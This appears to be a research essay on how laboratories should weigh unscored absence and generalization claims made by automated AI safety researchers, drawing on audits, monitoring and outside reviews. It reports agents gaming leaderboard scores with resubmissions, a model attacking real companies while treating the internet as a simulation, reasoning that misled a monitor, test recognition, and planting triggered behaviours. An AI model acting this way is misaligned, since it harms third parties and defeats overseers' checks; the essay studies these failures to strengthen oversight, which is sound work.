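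The contrast makes sense because the agents could try many methods and keep the best-scoring one, so an agent could score well even if it was poor at predicting which method would work. An agent gets no such feedback on an unscored claim and has to rely on its judgement. A record of detection claims is better evidence in this respect, provided the agent has to submit its answer before it learns anything about its score.

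Fable 5's 60% is weak evidence of skill. With 92 pairs, its 95% interval runs from about 50% to 69%, and the true uncertainty is larger because some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and if all of them had guessed independently, we would expect the best to score about 60% by luck. The models judged the same pairs, so the real effect of luck is probably smaller. Fable 5 also improved from 48% to 60% when the researchers let it reason for longer, and from 46% to 58% when it scored one proposal at a time, which is encouraging.

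Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with research. When Baig and colleagues reversed the order of two proposals, a model's stated probability that one was better could change by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to whether a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. A developer might be able to fix such problems, in which case a low score would understate what the model can do.

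TASTE measures whether a model prefers the same proposal as a researcher, not whether that proposal would have led to better research. A model that understood the field better than the researchers would lose points wherever it disagreed with them. A model could also score well by imitating their habits. When Baig and colleagues gave models examples of earlier preferences, some of the models' explanations relied on which techniques particular researchers liked.

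The researchers agreed only on the clearer cases. Across all their initial ratings, held-out researchers agreed with a stated preference 53% of the time, barely more than chance. After discussion, the overall figure was 49%. Agreement reached 68% only for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion, and was higher still when the scores were at least two points apart. The 77% therefore describes how experts do on selected pairs, and its 95% interval runs from about 67% to 85%.

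The largest source of disagreement, at 23%, was that researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalize, which is what a generalization claim is about. Leike's plan needs people to recognise when an agent is wrong about such things, and these researchers often disagreed about them. But they were judging short proposals, and a finished experiment would give them more evidence.

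### Two research projects judged by people who had already done them

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on whole research projects. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, gave it to an agent, and asked one of the paper's authors to review the result. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't look up the answer because the paper is unpublished, and the reviewer has already spent months on the same problem.

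One project was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was to design a detector that warns when the data given to a model that works with tables no longer resembles the data the model was built for. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 of credit for using Claude, and further credit for experiments.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The reviewers found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own initial hypotheses. But they rejected both papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on the detector 1 out of 6. They criticized the choice of data and experiments and found the writing very hard to follow.

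In the detector project, the agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within the first fourteen hours, with about 110 hours left before the original deadline. It then argued that no such detector could exist and wrote its paper around that conclusion. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, called this "a huge leap". The experiments showed only that six signals had failed on data where the agent had mostly created the shifts artificially.

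A separate AI reviewer, which the agent had used throughout the project, made nearly the same criticism of the final draft. It pointed out that a negative result for six hand-designed measures doesn't show that no advantage exists. Earlier reviews had also been critical, and the agent had responded by adding qualifications and further checks but had kept the same approach.

In this case, competent technical work led to an unreliable absence claim. There was no sign of deliberate deception. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempts to cheat, and the main agent caught all five cases in which its helpers had invented or misrepresented results. The agent's engineering would have given a laboratory good reason to trust its code and measurements, but not its conclusion that a detector was impossible.

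The case also gives some support to Leike's view that people can check the work of agents at this level, since both reviewers were confident in their verdicts. But each was an expert on the exact question, and such reviews take days, which is one reason Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers. Reviewing all 1,601 proposed methods in the study by Chen and colleagues this way would take far too long, so people would have to choose which results to check.

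AI reviewers might help with that choice, but these two projects can't show how well. The agents' reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision. Both papers were poor, so, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, the reviewer may have recognised poor work or it may reject everything. To find out which, they would need to give it some good papers too, for the same reason that a suite of planted models needs clean ones.

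Two rejections are limited evidence, for several reasons. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Some members of the core research team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the study. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report that they had failed, which may have pushed the detector agent towards its negative conclusion. A paper whose claims are true can also fall short of a leading conference's standards.

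Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and different agent software. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days. It improved on the earlier attempt by finding data with a real shift, but it again ran experiments that were too small and made no original contribution. The problems are therefore unlikely to come only from Opus 4.8 or its software. Later models may still do better, and they plan to test more of them.

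Before the experiments, twelve collaborators who work on AI research, evaluation or policy predicted what would happen. Ten correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid. But nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, which did not happen. Even informed people found it hard to guess which research skills the agents would have. A reader who has to guess the odds that the agents' skill is general rather than narrow should therefore try a range of odds. After a long and excellent record on planted models, the expected reliability of an unscored claim ranges from 60%, at odds of 3 to 1 against general skill, to 80%, at odds of 3 to 1 in favour of it.

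## Using absence and generalization conclusions that have no record

An unscored conclusion has a sizeable chance of being wrong even when the automated researcher has an excellent record. A laboratory can't just discard it, because the laboratory has to decide whether to release the model, and people who searched the model themselves would also end up claiming that something is absent. The laboratory can instead judge the conclusion by its evidence, as it would a stranger's report.

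### What the search would have found

The strength of an absence claim depends on how likely the search was to find the fault if it existed. A ten-minute search of model M by an agent with a perfect detection record is weaker evidence than a week-long search by a mediocre agent. The report should therefore state which models or transcripts the agent covered, which tools it used and for how long, what it would have counted as a fault, what it left out, and why it stopped.

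Published absence claims often give much less detail. In a note about its own security, METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that an "initial scan" of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. METR promised a fuller account, but the sentence about the scan doesn't give the number of evaluations covered or the signs of hacking it looked for, so a reader learns only that METR had found no case so far.

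A second search adds most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that M has a second goal of the kinds testers plant. If an agent that finds 60% of such goals and raises a false alarm on 10% of clean models reports none, the chance falls to 10%. A second search with the same error rates that also reports none lowers it to about 5% if its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, but leaves it at 10% if it makes the same mistakes. People, or a model from another developer, are more likely to make different mistakes than a copy of the same agent is.

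A copy can still catch some errors. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5 kept treating the real internet as a simulation during its attack. It clearly recognised signs of the real internet at only about 1% of its actions. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. The long run had apparently biased the model, so a copy without that history could catch the mistake. But a fresh copy would still have any bias that the model learned in training.

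Outside reviewers can also check a conclusion without repeating the search. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes the absence claim that severe, pervasive and still unknown misalignment is very unlikely in its models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that part of the report for METR using only Anthropic's internal version of it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Reviewers who see only the report can find weak arguments in it but not transcripts that Anthropic overlooked.

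For another part of the report, METR had a private version and extensive other non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Because the two reviews covered different questions, comparing them doesn't show what the extra access changed. Still, a review deserves more weight if the reviewers could look at the underlying data.

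### Reading the research run

An agent's final report may leave out an abandoned lead or a search that stopped early, so somebody should also read the record of the run that produced it. Three 2026 case studies from Arcadia Impact show how much this can reveal. In each run, four to six Claude agents worked on a task and submitted findings. A program scored the findings on a hidden measure and posted the scores on a leaderboard. A typical run lasted about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions.

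The researchers' most useful tool was a check-in, in which they branched off an agent's conversation partway through the run and asked the agent what it was working on. Another model then rated, from 0 to 100, how well the agent's stated goal and its behaviour matched what the researchers wanted.

In the first case, the agents had to teach a model invented combinations of concepts. The score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. But the check-ins showed that one agent had dropped its own work to copy a competitor, another had begun to optimize directly against the hidden measure, and a third had submitted more than ten near-duplicates, hoping one would score well by chance.

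The second task was to plant a behaviour with a secret trigger so firmly that it would survive later training. The agents reached the maximum score almost immediately, then designed harder tests and used them to find methods that worked. Arcadia Impact considers this by far the most successful of the three runs, although the official score could not have shown it. The agents' descriptions also became so hard to follow that the researchers had trouble verifying the work. One reader of the case studies suggested having agents submit written instructions and scoring what a separate agent produces from them, so that methods would have to be explained clearly.

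In the third case, the agents had to collect evidence for a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers were adopting Claude's opinions. They soon worked out that the AI judge's scores were noisy, and started resubmitting the same text. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. When the researchers intervened, the agents continued to chase the score. The team repeated the run with a different Claude model, and the researcher dismissed the result entirely. Some real research did appear in the check-ins. For example, one agent that had restarted with no memory of the contest began to collect data from a research forum, but it went back to chasing the score after it lost first place.

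The researcher's impression was too favourable in the first case and too harsh in the rerun of the third. Arcadia Impact also suspects that researchers who already have a view of a run will ask an AI system to search the logs for what they expect. A laboratory can reduce this risk by writing its questions before anyone sees the agent's conclusion. For an absence claim, the laboratory might ask which leads the agent dropped and whether the agent stopped because it ran out of ideas or out of time.

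Agents can lie in a check-in, so readers also need to compare what an agent wrote with what it did. They should read the actions alone first, and then again with the agent's explanations, to have a chance to catch problems that a single reading would miss. In Anthropic's tests of one of its monitors, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the attack when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it couldn't. But in an incident involving an internal research model, the monitor raised an alarm only because the model had mentioned the harm in its reasoning.

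### Predictions and late scores

A laboratory can later score some conclusions that it can't score now if it registers a prediction when the report arrives. The prediction needs a date, a measure and a result that would count as wrong. For example, "The fix will hold in the next model" could become "after the same training, the next model will flatter the user on at most 10 of the testers' 100 prompts". The testers can mark this right or wrong before the model's release.

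Events can score an absence claim in only one direction. An incident can refute "M has no hidden goal", but a quiet period cannot confirm it. If *p* is the initial probability that M has such a goal, and *h* is the chance that the goal would come to light in any one quarter, the probability after *k* quiet quarters is

*p*(1 − *h*)^*k* / [*p*(1 − *h*)^*k* + 1 − *p*].

Suppose *p* is 20%. A quiet year lowers the probability to less than 2% if *h* is 50%, but only to 17% if *h* is 5%. The goals that matter most are those a model would hide until it has a good opportunity. Such a model would have a very low *h*, so a quiet year would be only weak evidence that it has no hidden goal.

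This lopsidedness can badly distort a record. Suppose an agent makes 100 absence claims, 20 of them false, and *h* is 5% for each false one. After a year, incidents will have refuted about four. If the laboratory counts the other 96 as correct, the agent's record will be 96% instead of the true 80%. If it counts only the claims that events have settled, the record will be zero out of four. The laboratory should instead list the 96 as open, along with any later searches, and not calculate a percentage.

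A period can also have no recorded incidents because nobody was checking for them. The earliest of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026. Anthropic and its evaluation partner did not know until late July that the test machines had internet access, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reports that Anthropic began its review only after agents running on OpenAI's models had hacked another company. Until July, the months without a known incident would have looked like evidence of safety.

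A laboratory can predict the result of a search and score the prediction as correct or incorrect. For example, it could predict that a second team with different tools will search M for 100 hours by 1 March and find no hidden goal. If the team finds nothing, the prediction is correct, although M might still have a goal that neither team could find.

An agent's explanation that has no answer key can also be tested through the predictions it implies. For example, Anthropic's first explanation of the Mythos 5 attack implied that evidence of a real target should have stopped the model. Anthropic tested this by adding such evidence to the transcript just before the model committed to the attack. The model then acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%. Contrary to the prediction, it still went ahead about 45% of the time, roughly as often as without the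 edit.

### Two failed reassurances at Anthropic

Anthropic's pre-release audits had found no sign of misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed. Their main weakness was coverage. Anthropic had never run a test using a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution among the permitted targets. The incidents also involved runs with 10 to 34 hours of active work, and Anthropic is now adapting its audits to include runs of thousands of turns.

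In Anthropic's later simulation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions at a rate of roughly 80%. That is probably higher than the rate in a fixed test, because the automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. But it suggests that the behaviour was common in this situation, and Anthropic could have repeated its old scenarios many more times without seeing it.

The audits did contain a faint signal. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of them on tasks designed to teach appropriate boundaries, such as accepting failure when something legitimately blocked its work. The version trained without these tasks scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between runs. Employees also found that version much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. Anthropic is now reasonably confident that leaving out the tasks was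 a mistake. A finding of no real difference between versions is also an absence claim, and should be reported with the size of difference the tests could have missed.

The second reassurance came from the July search of 141,006 transcripts, which missed the set containing the fourth incident. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent's search because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, and it noticed the omission only while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

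This was also a failure of coverage. Testers could have hidden fake incidents among the 141,006 transcripts and measured how many the scan found, but even a perfect score would have given no information about transcripts outside that group. The gap came to light before METR had begun its investigation, simply because Anthropic had to gather the files for someone else, and this is a point in favour of outside review.

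The later scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found no further case as severe. This result deserves much more confidence than the July search because the scan covered far more, including training environments and many evaluations unrelated to security. It should still reassure a reader more about some kinds of incident than others. The next table assumes that, before the scan, the reader put the chance of one further incident of each kind at 50%. The chances of detection are illustrative.

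| Possible further incident | Chance that the scan would find it | Probability after the scan finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the four known incidents | 90% | 9% |
| Shows internet access, but the harm is hard to recognise | 50% | 33% |
| Shows no sign of internet access, or is not in the scanned set | 0% | 50% |

The 90% is generous, because the scan's only test was the four incidents Anthropic already knew about, all from one partner's evaluations. The 50% allows for the possibility that persuasive reasoning misled the Claude model that reviewed the flagged transcripts, as it had misled Anthropic's monitor.

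The scan is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's records don't contain many more attacks like the known ones. But it is very weak evidence that the models have no other serious misalignment, because they may never have been in a situation that would reveal it. It also can't show how the next model will behave.

Anthropic could make a future scan more informative by planting fake incidents of several kinds beforehand, including some that leave no obvious sign of internet access. If the scan found all 50 of 50 planted incidents, the 95% interval for its recall on those kinds would start at 93%. With four out of four, it starts at 51%, even if we ignore Anthropic's prior knowledge. Anthropic has also given METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and permission to interview employees, initially for eight weeks, so METR could find gaps in the search as well as mistakes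 in the analysis.

### When ten reports share one mistake

Bowkis and colleagues explain why a large number of reassuring reports can fail to make up for the weakness of each one, even if every report is correct within its stated uncertainty. In their example, an agent writes ten papers, each with evidence that the next model is not scheming. Together the papers look convincing, but all ten might assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. If that theory is wrong, the evidence in all ten may no longer support the conclusion.

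Suppose each report alone doubles the odds that a model is safe. Ten independent reports multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which turns an even chance into 99.9%. If all ten rest on the same assumption and add nothing beyond it, they multiply the odds by only 2, which turns an even chance into 67%.

Real cases usually fall somewhere in between. Suppose that if the shared assumption is right, a safe model always gets a reassuring report and an unsafe model gets one half of the time, independently for each report. If the assumption is wrong, both kinds of model always get reassuring reports. When the reader is confident in the assumption with probability *q*, ten reassuring reports multiply the odds of safety by

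1 / [(1 − *q*) + *q*/1,024].

| Confidence in the shared assumption | Effect of ten reports on the odds | Limit for any number of reports |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | × 2 | × 2 |
| 90% | × 10 | × 10 |
| 99% | × 91 | × 100 |
| 100% | × 1,024 | No limit |

If the laboratory is 90% confident in the assumption its ten reports share, an eleventh report adds almost nothing. An experiment that raised that confidence to 99% would make the existing ten about nine times as valuable. The laboratory should therefore group its reports by shared assumption and test the most important assumption before asking for more reports.

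Bowkis and colleagues identify three sources of shared error. Agents may share weights and training data, human reviewers may share biases, and the research may rely on the same methods. Some connections are easy to spot, such as two papers that use the same tool. Others appear only across a larger group of papers, no two of which seem related. Connections can also change suddenly. For example, if a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every result based on the assumption that it couldn't may fail together.

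In both runs of Arcadia Impact's third task, for example, the agents calculated Claude's share of the code in a popular framework for testing AI models and used the figure as their main evidence. Nobody had suggested this, and the two runs used different Claude models, but anyone who treated the runs as independent would have counted the same idea twice.

The same problem arises in Anthropic's *Risk Report*, which concludes from four kinds of evidence that unknown severe misalignment is "very unlikely". Experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment of the current ones each suggest that it is "unlikely". Experience with adversarially designed training and an examination of how the current models were trained each suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely". Combining these into a stronger conclusion is reasonable only to the extent that the four kinds of evidence could fail independently.

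One possible shared failure is that models recognise tests more often than researchers believe. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes Anthropic's concern that this could weaken behavioural tests as evidence of alignment. Test recognition could make both earlier and current models look safer than they are, so the arguments based on each give less support than two independent arguments would. Examining the training process may be less exposed to this error. The report also includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment, which could help find mistakes in the argument but may have the same gaps as any evidence Claude supplied.

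Bowkis and colleagues mention Bayesian belief networks as one way to keep track of these connections. Such a network is a diagram that links each conclusion to the results and assumptions it depends on, with a probability for each link. It helps only with connections that somebody has noticed. Asking an agent to choose a few key papers would simplify the diagram, but the laboratory would then have to trust the agent's choice.

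They also propose asking an agent to produce a few new studies that capture what a large collection of papers has shown. Researchers would score these studies by how well a separate agent could predict the collection's conclusions from them, and people could then check the new studies. A high score would show that the new studies represented the collection well, but they could still contain any mistake that ran through the whole collection.

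### A completed record sheet

The laboratory can now enter the four conclusions about model M on a record sheet, which it fills in when the report arrives, before anyone opens the answer key. Suppose the agent is the one from the yearly rotation example, which found 60% of sealed plants and raised false alarms on 10% of clean models, and that 11 of its 18 removal claims held up when testers used a hidden trigger.

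| Claim | Credit | Evidence | Required checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| M flatters users | 86%, if half of all models have a plant; the laboratory repeats the experiments for one such claim in four | Transcripts in which M praises poor work | Compare with the answer key |
| Our training removed the flattery | 61%; no checks skipped | The agent's own tests before and after training | Run the testers' 100 prompts on both versions of M, then try variants |
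| M has no other hidden goal | None | A 30-hour search with listed tools found nothing, which lowers the chance of a goal like the plants from 20% to 10% | A person reads the run; a second team using another developer's model searches for 100 hours by 1 March |
| The fix will hold in the next model | None | The same training reduced flattery in two of three other existing models | Before release, test the prediction that the next model flatters on at most 10 of the 100 prompts; after release, check a sample of conversations |

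"None" means that the agent's record doesn't reduce the checking the laboratory needs to do, not that the claim is probably false. The 10% in the third row covers only goals like the ones testers plant. For goals that the search could not have found, the reader's initial probability stays the same.

The testers then open the answer key and confirm that M was planted with flattery. On their prompts, flattery has fallen from 70 out of 100 to zero, and the variants produce none either. They add both results to the agent's record, with a note that the second covers only the prompts they tried.

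By 1 March, the second team has found no hidden goal. The testers mark the prediction about the search as correct but leave the absence claim open, though two searches now support it. Later they train the next model in the same way, and it flatters on 25 of the 100 prompts. They mark the generalization claim as wrong, and it becomes the agent's first recorded result for that type of claim.
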